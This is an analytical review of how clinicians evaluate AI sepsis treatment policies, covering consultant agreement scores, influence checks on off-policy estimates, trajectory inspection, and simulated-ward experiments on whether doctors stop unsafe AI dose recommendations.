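Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal reported the study with consultants in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*. They wanted to compare the AI Clinician, whose development Faisal had helped to lead, with a newer policy of their own. The newer policy works in hourly steps, uses the patient's whole history instead of only the current state, and recommends exact doses instead of choosing from a grid.

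The three consultants worked for the Imperial College Healthcare Trust and had experience treating sepsis. Each saw the histories of the same 10 patients from the Boston records. The selection was random, except that every history had to cover at least 48 hours and at least half of the patients had to have received vasopressors at some point, since only 35% of patients in the full data had. A screen showed the patient's past data, and the consultant entered a dose of each drug and how uncertain they were about it.

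Li and colleagues treated each answer as a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the consultant's preferred dose, and made the curve wider when the consultant was less certain. They then used these curves to score the doses that the original doctors gave, those of the AI Clinician and those of the newer policy.

### P-score, C-score and zero count

The height of consultant $i$'s curve at dose $a$ is the probability density

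$$f_i(a) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i\sqrt{2\pi}}\; e^{-(a-\mu_i)^2/2\sigma_i^2}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the preferred dose and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation. With $N$ consultants, the two main scores are

$$P(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(a), \qquad C(a) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : f_i(a) \ge 0.01\,\}$$

The P-score is the average height of the consultants' curves at a given dose, so it is highest for doses near their own choices. The C-score is the share of consultants whose curve is at least 0.01 at that dose. Li and colleagues interpret it as the proportion who could have chosen the dose "with 99% confidence". The zero count is the share of decisions with a C-score of zero, where the dose was outside all three consultants' ranges.

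Suppose a policy recommends 150 millilitres of fluid an hour, and the consultants have given these answers:

| Consultant | Preferred dose, mL/hour | Standard deviation | Density at 150, in mL/hour | Density at 150, in litres/hour | True 99% range, mL/hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 25 | 0.0022 | 2.2 | 36 to 164 |
| B | 140 | 20 | 0.0176 | 17.6 | 88 to 192 |
| C | 250 | 50 | 0.0011 | 1.1 | 121 to 379 |

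When the dose is measured in millilitres, only Consultant B's density reaches 0.01, so the C-score is 1/3. The P-score is (0.0022 + 0.0176 + 0.0011)/3, or about 0.007, with 84% of it coming from Consultant B's density. Because Consultant B accepts the dose, it does not add to the zero count.

The same dose in litres has a C-score of 1 and a P-score of about 7. The patient and the consultants' opinions are unchanged, but a density is a probability per unit of dose, so it becomes 1,000 times larger when the unit is 1,000 times larger. The meaning of a fixed cut-off of 0.01 therefore depends on the unit. The real 99% range of a normal distribution extends 2.58 standard deviations either side of the centre, and the cut-off matches it only if the standard deviation is about 1.45 units.

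The C-score can be much too strict or much too lenient, depending on the unit. In millilitres, Consultant C's curve peaks at 0.008, so the C-score would count this consultant as rejecting even the dose of 250 they had just entered. In litres, it would count Consultant A as accepting up to 196 millilitres an hour, well above the true limit of 164. Counting a dose as acceptable when it is within 2.58 standard deviations of the consultant's choice would avoid both errors.

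Li and colleagues do not give the unit they used for doses. If their published averages follow the formula, the unit can't have been millilitres an hour, because P-scores for fluid of about 0.45 would require some consultants to be certain of the dose to within a millilitre or so. The unit was probably larger, which would make the C-score too lenient for at least some answers. Changing the unit multiplies every P-score for a drug by the same factor, so it doesn't affect how the policies rank on that score, though it could change their ranking on the C-score.

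### The results

| Source of the doses | Fluid, P-score | Fluid, C-score | Fluid, zero count | Vasopressor, P-score | Vasopressor, C-score | Vasopressor, zero count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded doctors | 0.454 | 0.578 | 0.133 | 0.584 | 0.700 | 0.033 |
| AI Clinician | 0.434 | 0.622 | 0.100 | 0.286 | 0.467 | 0.233 |
| Newer policy | 0.448 | 0.644 | 0.033 | 0.488 | 0.644 | 0.033 |

For fluid, both policies had higher C-scores than the recorded doctors and recommended fewer doses that all three consultants would have ruled out, but the recorded doctors had a slightly higher P-score. For vasopressors, the recorded doctors had the highest P-score and C-score, and the AI Clinician did worst on all three measures.

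The zero counts are all multiples of 1/30 and the C-scores multiples of 1/90. This fits three consultants each judging the same 30 decisions, probably three per patient. The AI Clinician's zero count for vasopressors would then be 7 decisions out of 30, compared with 1 for the newer policy. If the 30 decisions were independent, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.03 or 0.07, depending on whether the newer policy's one failure was also among the AI Clinician's seven. But the decisions come from only 10 patients, so the evidence is weaker. The gaps for fluid are smaller. The newer policy's C-score differs from the recorded doctors' by six of the 90 judgements. Li and colleagues call the study a small pilot to test their procedure, and accept that a full validation would need more people.

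The AI Clinician may also have scored lower because its doses were coarse. It can only pick one of five dose levels, and its developers converted each level to its median dose. A consultant who was fairly sure they wanted a dose near the edge of a level could reject the median even though the AI Clinician had picked the right level. The newer policy's training also included an explicit goal of imitating the recorded doctors, which should partly explain its higher agreement with other doctors.

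The recorded doctors' own scores are a useful check on the method. In 42% of the judgements about fluid, the consultant's range excluded the dose the patient had received. Li and colleagues suggest that a recorded dose that all three consultants rule out may reflect something missing from the data. Only the doctor at the bedside could see the patient. Larger studies confirm that doctors also differ from one another, so a policy could treat patients as well as a typical doctor and still score far below 1. Scoring each consultant against the other two would have given a fairer target.

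### Agreeing with doctors or improving on them

Suppose all three consultants would withhold vasopressors from a patient who would do better on a low dose. A policy that recommended the low dose would have a C-score of zero, the same as a policy that recommended an overdose.

The AI Clinician's low scores for vasopressors are hard to interpret. Its developers had presented its greater use of vasopressors as a possible improvement on ordinary care. When doctors in the 2018 test data gave a different dose from the one it recommended, they gave a lower dose 75% of the time. The consultants may also have preferred lower doses, but the scores do not show whether they considered its doses too high or too low.

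Li and colleagues answer that recommendations must be similar enough to doctors' choices to seem safe and reasonable, but different enough to improve care. They regard the C-score as the better measure of this because it gives full marks to any dose within a consultant's range, even if it differs from the preferred dose. The C-score therefore allows small improvements but does not detect them, since every dose within the range gets the same mark, and it penalises any improvement large enough to surprise the consultants.

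In *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise in optimal treatment*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) describe the same tendency to recommend more vasopressor as overdosing and a risk to patients. For patients with milder organ failure, their program learns from the value of the doses doctors gave instead of searching for better doses, and the resulting policy uses less vasopressor. Its estimated survival rate was 97.81%, compared with 97.49% without this change and 83.26% for the doctors. All three figures depend on off-policy evaluation, so they can't be used to settle whether the extra vasopressor was a mistake.

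Pei and colleagues observe that a policy trained to imitate doctors reproduces their practice without improving on it, whereas one trained to maximize estimated survival tends to choose treatments whose effects cannot be verified from the records. Their system, R-LLMC, chooses among eight proposed doses. With only one proposal it would imitate doctors, and with more it can depart further from their practice. Scoring it on agreement with doctors would therefore tend to favour fewer proposals, even if patients would benefit from more.

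Doctors and learned policies can both be judged by the same written rules for which decisions are dangerous. Festor and colleagues used expert opinion and published research to define four kinds of dangerous decision, including giving almost no treatment for very low blood pressure and giving the maximum dose of vasopressor when blood pressure is high. Doctors made one of these decisions in 21,489 of 984,269 recorded steps. The AI Clinician would have done so in 20,079, and a version trained with penalties for these decisions in 18,929. Under these rules a policy can do better than doctors, which is impossible if their choices are the standard. But the rules flag only about 2% of the doctors' decisions, and some doctors may have had good reasons that the records omit.

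### Counting matches with recorded doses

Many papers use no consultants and instead count how often a policy picks the dose in the patient's record. This is cheap and can cover hundreds of thousands of decisions by doctors who had seen the patient. However, the record contains only one doctor's choice and does not show how sure that doctor was or what else would have been acceptable. On a grid of 25 treatments, a dose just outside the recorded level counts as a miss, the same as an extreme overdose.

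Match rates also favour policies that do very little. In the 2018 test data, doctors gave a vasopressor dose close to the AI Clinician's recommendation 58% of the time. But patients were on no vasopressor 83% of the time, so a policy of never giving one would have matched the records more often.

It is also unclear whether a high match rate is good. The new policy that Wanjari tested matched doctors less often overall than one trained by an existing method (64.2% against 68.7%) but more often in the last few steps of a stay (86.4% against 75.0%). Wanjari takes the lower overall figure as a sign that the policy does more than imitate doctors, and the higher final figure as a sign that it is safe. If both readings are allowed, almost any pattern of agreement could count in a policy's favour. The separate evidence that the policy is an improvement comes from values it learned during its own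 training, and the stroke study described earlier found that predictions of this kind could be many times too high.

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* instead uses the regression test described earlier, with outcomes such as how long patients took to maintain a stable blood pressure without vasopressors. Disagreement counts against a policy only if patients did better when doctors ignored it, although differences in how ill the patients were can still distort the result. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) still relies on expert opinion, but it uses experts' ratings of the quality of different treatments on a grid, so a dose can score well even if no expert would have chosen it first.

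## Clinicians checking the patient records behind a policy's estimated value

The three consultants often disagreed with the AI Clinician's vasopressor doses, but their answers could not show who was right. Clinicians can also check the evidence for a policy by reading the patient records behind its estimated value, or the recoveries a model predicts if its advice is followed. Two studies tried this in 2020. One found an estimate that depended heavily on a single doubtful blood pressure reading. The other found that the AI Clinician's method could recommend a high dose because the only six patients recorded as receiving it had all survived.

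### Measuring the influence of one record

Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, calculate how much an estimate would change without each recorded step, then show clinicians the steps that matter most. A step, or transition, consists of the patient's state, the treatment, the reward and the state that followed. The influence of step $j$ is

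$$I_j = \hat{v}_{-j} - \hat{v}, \qquad \tilde{I}_j = \frac{|I_j|}{|\hat{v}|}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the policy's estimated value from all the records and $\hat{v}_{-j}$ is the estimate without step $j$. The second formula expresses the change as a share of the estimate, and the researchers flagged any step above 5%.

Importance sampling gives a weight to a whole stay, so the calculation removes a whole patient:

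$$I_j = \frac{\hat{v} - w_j R_j}{N-1}$$

In the first section's example, 20 of 100 patients received the high dose, each with a weight of 5, and 15 of them survived, so the estimate was 0.75. Removing one high-dose survivor changes the estimate by (0.75 − 5)/99 = −0.043, or 5.7% of its value. Removing any other patient raises the estimate by about 1%. In the version with three decisions, one survivor had a weight of 125 and the estimate was 1.25. Removing that patient reduces the estimate to zero, an influence of 100%.

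All 15 high-dose survivors in the first version exceed the 5% threshold because the sample is small, and their records may still be accurate. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) criticises the ad hoc rules researchers use to judge influential data and offers a statistical test of whether the largest influence exceeds ordinary sampling variation.

Fitted Q evaluation needs a longer calculation, because removing a step also changes the predicted value of the earlier steps that lead to it. Gottesman and colleagues tested a version that estimates a treatment's value by averaging over similar patients who received it, so a step with few similar neighbours tends to have more influence. They derived exact formulas, which avoid refitting the model thousands of times.

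If no step exceeds the threshold, the researchers treat the estimate as apparently reliable but warn that it could still be wrong for other reasons. If any do, a clinician judges whether each shows what typically happens after that treatment. The researchers can then correct or remove a faulty record, limit their claims to patients whose estimates don't depend on it, or abandon the estimate. No clinician is needed when an influential step leads to a state where no similar patient received the policy's next treatment, because the records then cannot support an estimate.

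The researchers tried these rules on simulated cancer patients, for whom they knew the policy's true value. The rules flagged nothing in a case where the estimate was within 1% of the truth, and found a dead end of this kind in a case where it was 38% off. But they flagged steps in two other cases, one with an error of 8% and one with an error of 23%. The researchers expected a clinician to recognise the patients as typical in one of these two cases and as outliers in the other, but did not test this with a clinician.

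### Six flagged steps in intensive care

The researchers consulted an intensive care doctor about real patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The policy recommended the most common treatment among the 50 most similar recorded steps, so it stayed close to ordinary practice. The reward depended mainly on the patient's next blood pressure reading. The method flagged six of the 6,863 steps from 346 stays, few enough for one person to review.

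One of the six steps changed the estimate by 29%. The patient's blood pressure had dropped sharply, but nobody had given any treatment. The doctor saw that the patient was alert, with normal urine output and stable pressure before and after, and concluded that the reading was either an error or a brief, harmless dip. When the researchers replaced the reading with the last normal value, 80 mm Hg, and repeated the analysis, the step no longer stood out.

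In another flagged step, a patient's consciousness and blood pressure both worsened suddenly, but treatment began only at the next step. The doctor blamed the apparent delay on a wrong time stamp. When the researchers moved two doses of fluid one step earlier, the flagged step also lost its high influence.

The doctor's explanation of the first case is convincing because several other measurements support it. The second correction is riskier because, if the staff really were slow to respond, it replaced an accurate record of a delay with a false record of prompt treatment. The drop in influence shows that the estimate depended on the timing, but it doesn't show which timing was correct. The paper doesn't report conclusions about the other four steps or how far the corrections moved the policy's estimated value. The doctor was also a collaborator on the project, so the review was not independent.

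### Accurate records can still be too few

Checking one record at a time can miss a problem that two records share. Suppose weighted importance sampling gives two survivors a weight of 1,000 each, and gives 98 other patients, half of whom survived, a weight of 1 each. The estimated survival rate is 98%. Removing either heavily weighted patient lowers it by about 2 percentage points, because the other still dominates, so a check of single records would flag neither. Removing both lowers it to 50%. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) describes this problem in regression, where a group of records can decide the result even though each one looks unimportant when checked alone.

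A clinician may also find nothing wrong with the records behind an estimate when there are far too few of them to support it. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, evaluated several sepsis policies on 2,297 test patients and repeated the analysis with 50 different divisions of the data. The average effective sample sizes for the policies trained by reinforcement learning were between 1.7 and 19.3. A policy of random doses had the highest estimated value, 97.9 out of 100, compared with 71.6 for the clinicians, but its effective sample size was only 1.6. That score is worthless, even though a clinician who read the one or two records behind it would probably find accurate accounts of patients who survived.

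### Comparing predicted recoveries with the full notes

*Trajectory Inspection* starts from the policy's advice and examines what the model predicts will happen next. The researchers, one of whom is a doctor, rebuilt the AI Clinician using its published code and 20,090 intensive care admissions. They searched for suspicious cases, in which either the policy recommended far more aggressive treatment than doctors usually gave or the model predicted much better outcomes than patients actually had.

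For each selected patient, they simulated five stays. At each four-hour step, the policy chose a dose and the model drew the patient's next state from its table of probabilities. Each simulation ended in survival or death, or after 20 steps. The team compared the simulations with the real measurements and with the full clinical notes, which were not part of the model's data, and described two patients in detail.

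The first patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors had reduced or stopped her fluid and vasopressors, and were giving her drugs to remove excess fluid. An earlier scan had shown signs of fluid in her lungs. The policy recommended restarting both treatments at higher doses, which would probably have made any fluid in her lungs worse. In two of the five simulations, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors, although doctors would normally wean a patient off the drug and watch for problems first. Her simulated blood pressure also barely changed after the drug, but her real blood pressure had risen soon after an earlier dose.

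The second patient had collapsed and turned out to have advanced lung cancer. He, his family and his doctors eventually chose comfort care, and he died. In all five simulations, he was alive after 90 days. The reviewers found this implausible, because changing his fluid and vasopressor doses could not have treated the tumour. The model had no information about the cancer or the switch to comfort care.

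### Why the model made these predictions

Two patients are too few to show how common a fault is, so the team looked for the same patterns in the whole dataset. The early discharges came partly from how the AI Clinician's developers prepared the records. The developers cut each stay off after 20 steps and attached the patient's 90-day outcome, as if the stay had ended there. The model does not track how many steps have passed, so it cannot learn that these artificial endings happen only at step 20, and it overestimates the chance of leaving at every earlier step. The developers had checked the average length of simulated stays, but an average can look right even when too many stays are short.

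Simulated patients were also discharged on vasopressors far too often. Among stays that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% of simulated ones ended with the patient on the drug, compared with 4.9% of real ones. One likely cause is that each four-hour step records the highest dose given, so a patient who stopped the drug early in the last step appears to leave while still receiving it. The artificial endings may also contribute.

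A simpler explanation for the high doses is the small number of examples behind them. The bypass patient's state appeared 632 times in the training data, but doctors had given the policy's recommended dose only six of those times. All six patients survived, compared with 148 of the 161 (92%) who received the most common treatment. If the recommended dose had the same survival rate as the most common treatment, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time. The six examples narrowly passed the developers' minimum of five.

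The policy made similar recommendations in other states. In the 100 states where doctors had most rarely chosen the policy's recommendation, that recommendation was based on an average of 6.4 examples. The usual treatment in 99 of these states included no vasopressor, but the policy recommended vasopressors in 87. Some of the AI Clinician's greater use of vasopressors may therefore be due to chance. The team chose these states because their recommendations had the fewest examples, so the result may not apply to the other states, but these 100 account for 26.2% of the recorded steps.

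The reviewers' main contribution was to notice that the predictions made no medical sense. Counting cases then revealed the likely causes. The team suggested preparing the data differently, accounting for sample size, adding information about surgery and other illnesses, and revising the reward. It did not retrain the policy with these changes, so the study does not show whether they would produce better advice.

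### Extreme cases and hindsight

Both methods select extreme cases, so the share of these that are faulty cannot reliably be used to estimate the share among all recommendations. That would require a random sample. The search for aggressive treatment would also miss cases where the policy wrongly withheld drugs. The other method would find such a case only if the model predicted a surprisingly good outcome for that patient.

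Reviewers also know the patient's outcome. The bypass patient recovered without the extra drugs, so the policy's advice looks unnecessary. There was other evidence against the advice in her case, but a reviewer who reasoned only from the outcome would reject any departure from treatment that had gone well. Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CANDOR* that clinicians may also consistently overestimate or underestimate the effects of an uncommon treatment. Reviewers could reduce these biases by judging the decision before they read what happened next, but they did not do so in either 2020 study.

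Even a fair review that finds no fault is weak evidence for the policy. It rules out some problems that could have inflated the estimate, but the records may still omit doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment, and the patients who received it may have been healthier to begin with.

### Automated tests and realism ratings

Some recent work uses written rules in place of a reviewer. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, compared two sepsis policies. Fitted Q evaluation gave a slightly higher estimated value to the one that imitated doctors more closely (65.3 against 63.4). Ren and Liao then raised each patient's lactate, a chemical that builds up when tissues lack oxygen, and left the other measurements unchanged. Under the guidelines, patients should get more treatment when lactate rises, but the policy with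 the higher estimate reduced its combined dose of fluid and vasopressor by about 15% at moderate to high lactate levels.

Ren and Liao think the policy had copied doctors who were withdrawing treatment from dying patients. This is an inference, because their data did not label such patients. A clinician could test it by reading the notes, as the reviewers did for the man with lung cancer. The automated test takes less work and covers every patient, but it finds only the faults its designers thought to look for.

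Clinicians have also rated simulated patients without checking any policy's estimate. In *Organ-Agents* (2025), 15 critical care physicians each reviewed 30 simulations, and average scores for realism were mostly between 3.8 and 4.2 out of 5. In *InterGenEHR+* (2026), four clinicians rated simulated patients on a machine that oxygenates the blood, without knowing which model had produced them, and average scores ranged from 3.68 to 4.20. A simulation can look realistic and still be wrong about what a treatment does. For example, the lung cancer patient's simulated survival might have seemed reasonable to someone who had not read his notes.

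Reviewing the steps that lead to a recommendation may matter more as language models begin to gather evidence before giving advice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) warns that a clinician who sees only the final recommendation may not notice an unstable process behind it. For instance, a program that reviews repeat prescriptions could ask fewer questions by skipping a kidney check.

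### Asking experts to fill the gaps

Experts can also add evidence to an estimate by predicting the results of treatments that patients did not receive. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) introduced an estimator that combines such predictions with the records, and tested it on toy problems and a simulator. Mandyam and colleagues found that flawed predictions can make an estimate worse than having none. They recommend using them only to fit the prediction model in the doubly robust estimator, and letting real outcomes correct it:

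$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \big[\, m_n + w_n\,(R_n - p_n) \,\big]$$

Here $m_n$ is the model's prediction for patient $n$ under the new policy, and $p_n$ is its prediction for the treatment the patient received. As before, $w_n$ is the patient's importance weight and $R_n$ is the real outcome.

In the example with 100 patients, suppose experts' predictions lead the model to expect 90% survival on the high dose. It therefore expects 18 survivors among the 20 patients who received that dose, but only 15 survived. The first term gives 0.90, and the second corrects for the difference by subtracting 5 × (18 − 15)/100 = 0.15, leaving an estimate of 0.75. If the researchers instead treated a prediction of 0.9 for each of the other 80 patients as a real outcome, they would get (15 + 72)/100 = 0.87.

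Mandyam and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate is unbiased even when the experts are biased, if the clinicians' treatment probabilities are known and clinicians sometimes gave each treatment the policy might choose. Bad predictions can still make the estimate noisier. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) shows that when many real patients have received a treatment, predictions about it need to be more accurate to help.

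None of this work shows how well practising clinicians would do. Mandyam and colleagues used an OpenAI model in their test on hospital records to predict patients' potassium levels after different doses. *APRIL* (Mandyam, 2025) also used language models, because experts' predictions are expensive, and found that adding more predictions usually helped only up to a point. The correction also works only if some real patients received the treatment. Otherwise, the records cannot reveal a wrong prediction, and the estimate for that treatment depends entirely on the expert's opinion.

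## Whether doctors notice unsafe sepsis advice, and whether their ratings predict what they do

A clinician reviewing a policy's past records has time to read the full notes, but a doctor at the bedside has to decide within minutes whether to use a recommended dose. A group at Imperial College London that included developers of the AI Clinician ran two experiments on such bedside decisions. In the first, advice changed what doctors prescribed, but their opinions of the explanations did not predict how closely they followed the advice. In the second, doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones.

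### Prescribing with and without advice

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, recruited 86 intensive care doctors with a median of 11 years' clinical experience. Each doctor worked through 16 cases on a computer, using data from real patients in the Boston records, and entered a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor for the next hour. The first four cases were practice. In the other 12, the doctor worked under one of four conditions:

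- **No advice:** the doctor saw only the patient's data.
- **Colleagues' doses:** a chart also showed the range of doses that doctors in the records had given to similar patients.
- **AI advice:** the screen showed the two doses that the AI Clinician recommended.
- **AI advice with an explanation:** the screen also listed five of the patient's measurements.

The AI Clinician had placed the patient in a group, and the five measurements were those on which the patient was closest to that group's average. The list therefore helped explain why the program had placed the patient there, but not why the recommended dose would help.

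Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could measure how much each kind of advice changed the dose. The table gives the average change from the dose doctors chose without advice, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Condition | Fluid, mL/hour | p-value | Vasopressor, micrograms/kg/min | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' doses | 70 (86) | 0.872 | 0.04 (0.06) | 0.201 |
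| AI advice | 90 (83) | 0.002 | 0.05 (0.09) | 0.010 |
| AI advice with an explanation | 85 (60) | 0.007 | 0.05 (0.09) | 0.002 |

These shifts are absolute values, so 50 millilitres more and 50 millilitres less both count as 50. Two groups of doctors given no advice would also differ a little by chance, so the averages overstate the effect of the advice. The p-values are a better guide, and they show a significant effect for the AI's doses but not for colleagues' doses. The explanation made no substantial difference.

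Nagendran and colleagues conclude that doctors were more open to influence from the AI than from their peers. But their reported tests compare each kind of advice with no advice, not with the other kind. The gap between 70 and 90 millilitres is small compared with standard deviations of more than 80. The AI's advice was also a single number, which is easier to copy than a chart of other doctors' doses.

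Prescriptions varied less from doctor to doctor when the recommended dose was lower than the usual one, but more when it was higher. Colleagues' doses had the same effect as the AI's. One possible reason is that a dose can't go below zero, so advice to give less pushes everyone into a narrower range, while advice to give more separates the doctors who follow it from those who don't. A hospital that adopted such a program to make treatment more uniform might make it less uniform for some patients.

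### Low ratings from doctors who had used the advice

After the experiment, the doctors gave the explanations low ratings for usefulness. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 2.22 among doctors still in training and 1.97 among consultants. Their ratings of how likely they were to use an AI system for sepsis prescriptions were also low, averaging 2.55 and 2.16 respectively. The same doctors had prescribed significantly different doses when they saw the AI's advice, although their questionnaire answers alone might have suggested that they would ignore it.

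Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not prescribe doses closer to the recommended ones. Nagendran and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that self-reports measure whether an explanation works. The result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers compared the ratings with how close the prescribed dose was to the recommended one, and a doctor who would have chosen that dose anyway also ends up close to it. On average, adding an explanation to the advice also made almost no difference to what doctors prescribed, so there may have been little effect for the ratings to predict.

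The doctors' general attitude to AI was no better a predictor. Longer-serving doctors tended to prescribe vasopressor doses slightly closer to the advice (r = −0.086, p = 0.047), but experience accounted for less than 1% of the variation. The researchers had run many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they sensibly treated this result as showing no real link.

### The simulated ward

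*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) moved the task from a laptop to a simulated intensive care ward. Each of 38 physicians assessed six patients with sepsis. A mannequin served as the patient, a researcher played the nurse, and the physician had a bedside monitor, a handover note and a paper chart. The physician prescribed both drugs for the next hour, then saw an AI system's recommendation on a large screen and could change the prescription.

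The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real program, with a safe and an unsafe version for each patient. They told the physicians that the system had done well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it on new patients. Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, always starting with a safe one to establish some trust.

One of the patients was a 33-year-old woman with infected, leaking heart valves and fluid in her lungs. The safe version recommended 30 millilitres of fluid an hour and 0.02 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute. The unsafe version recommended 278 millilitres and 0.47 micrograms, which would have strained her heart and added to the fluid in her lungs.

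For each recommendation, the physicians rated their agreement on a 5-point scale and separately said whether they would stop it if a machine were about to give the dose automatically. A physician might prefer 100 millilitres to a recommended 200 without thinking that 200 would harm the patient. The consultants' scores in the 2020 study did not distinguish between preferring a different dose and thinking the recommended one harmful.

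### What the physicians stopped

Physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the 152 safe ones (21% to 37%). The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones because it also counts cases in which the physician asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Festor and colleagues reason that the senior colleague would most likely have rejected the dose, which is plausible, but no senior colleague took part in the study.

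The abstract then compares this 92% with 29% for safe recommendations, but only the 92% counts requests for help. Physicians asked for help after 36% of safe recommendations, so including those requests would put the figure for safe recommendations between 36% and 65%. Many of the requests probably had little to do with the advice, since physicians had already asked for help in 40% of cases before they saw it. The share asking for help rose to 57% after an unsafe recommendation, which is better evidence that some physicians had noticed a problem.

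Physicians with less than five years in intensive care stopped 79% of unsafe doses and more experienced physicians stopped 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The less experienced group asked for a second opinion far more often, 70% of the time compared with 28%. Festor and colleagues suggest that junior doctors might use some such tools only if they can reach a senior doctor.

In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. If the physician wanted to stop the dose, the nurse argued for it, for example by pointing out that the AI had seen thousands more patients. If the physician was willing to accept it, the nurse raised doubts. The nurse changed the decisions of only two of the 38 physicians, both juniors who had meant to stop an unsafe dose and then accepted it.

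### Rejected advice can still move the dose

Physicians changed their own prescription in 46% of cases after seeing the recommendation. Fluid doses moved by an average of 80 millilitres an hour after safe advice and 40 after unsafe advice. Vasopressor doses moved by only 0.01 micrograms per kilogram per minute after safe advice, but by 0.08 after unsafe advice. The researchers also calculated how far each physician moved towards the recommendation:

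$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{final dose} - \text{initial dose}}{\text{recommended dose} - \text{initial dose}}$$

If a physician first chose 100 millilitres, saw a recommendation of 300 and settled on 150, the advice would have an influence of 0.25. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. If physicians move a similar fraction of the way toward the recommendation in both cases, an extreme recommendation will shift the dose more, which would explain the result for vasopressors.

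A physician can therefore stop a dangerous dose and still prescribe more than they first intended. An evaluation that counted only stopped doses would miss this shift of 0.08, which is about the size of a whole low dose of vasopressor. Festor and colleagues were somewhat reassured that the physicians most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion.

### Where the physicians looked

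In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used glasses to track the physicians' eyes, but got usable data from only 19 of the 38. They counted fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The AI screen drew an average of 704 fixations when the advice was safe and 962 when it was unsafe, 37% more.

Beside each recommendation, the screen showed four explanations:

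- how much better the program rated this dose than the alternatives
- how it expected the dose to change the patient's short-term risk of death
- which five measurements had counted most
- which three past patients had most influenced its training

The physicians did not look at the explanations significantly more when the advice was unsafe, though one hope for explanations is that doctors will study them to find the fault in a strange recommendation. The physicians averaged 94 fixations on an explanation when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that 19 people were too few to establish whether a difference of this size is real.

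The design also gave physicians little reason to study the explanations, because these were identical for the safe and unsafe versions of each case. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether an explanation that exposed a specific error would help. Physicians looked back at the chart or the monitor no more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues took this to mean that physicians made no visible attempt to find out what had gone wrong, but a physician who sees a dose many times too high may not need to check the chart again.

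As in the first experiment, the physicians' ratings did not match their behaviour. They rated the explanations as fairly useful overall, with an average of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but gave the one based on past patients only 1.4. Physicians' ratings did not correlate with how much they had looked at the explanation for any of the four. Looking is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because a confusing paragraph may take many more glances than a clear chart. The two experiments are good evidence that ratings and behaviour measure different things, but they don't show that behaviour is always the better guide to whether an explanation helped.

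### The physician as a safety test

Hospitals often rely on a doctor to catch a program's mistakes, and the simulated ward gives the error rates of that safeguard. In the language of medical testing, the physicians had a sensitivity of 83%, the share of unsafe recommendations they stopped, and a false positive rate of 29%, the share of safe ones they stopped. If a fraction $p$ of all recommendations is unsafe, the chance that a stopped one is unsafe is

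$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{stopped}) = \frac{0.83\,p}{0.83\,p + 0.29\,(1-p)}$$

In the experiment, a third of the recommendations were unsafe. A hospital would not use a program with that record, so the table also shows what would happen if the same physicians reviewed 1,000 recommendations from programs that made fewer unsafe ones.

| Unsafe recommendations | Unsafe and stopped | Unsafe and let through | Safe but stopped | Share of stopped ones that are unsafe |
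|---|---|---|---|---|
| 333 (as in the experiment) | 277 | 57 | 193 | 59% |
| 50 | 42 | 8 | 276 | 13% |
| 20 | 17 | 3 | 284 | 6% |

If 5% of recommendations are unsafe, only about 13% of the stopped ones are unsafe, because there are many more safe ones to stop by mistake. That share ranges from 11% to 17% across the confidence interval for the false positive rate. The last row may be closer to the AI Clinician, which made dangerous choices about 2% of the time under the rules that Festor and colleagues published in 2022.

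The doctors' review still protects patients. If 5% of the program's recommendations are unsafe, only about 1.2% of the ones doctors accept are unsafe. But doctors also reject more than a quarter of the safe recommendations. Those patients then receive the treatment the doctor would have given anyway, which is usually acceptable, but they lose the benefit if the program's dose was better.

The same arithmetic limits what doctors' rejections can show about a policy. Doctors with these error rates would stop 29% of the doses recommended by a perfectly safe policy, and 32% of those recommended by a policy that was dangerous one time in 20. A developer who knew only that doctors had stopped about 30% of a policy's doses could not tell which kind of policy it was without examining the stopped cases.

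### Reasons to stop a "safe" dose

Not all of the 29% count as mistakes, because "safe" meant only that the researchers did not consider the dose dangerous, and several quite different doses can meet that standard. Before seeing any advice, the 19 physicians with eye-tracking data chose fluid doses that were on average 217 millilitres an hour away from the group's mean for the same patient, more than twice the average shift that the AI's advice produced in either experiment. Many of these physicians would therefore still see a recommendation near the middle of the group's doses as wrong.

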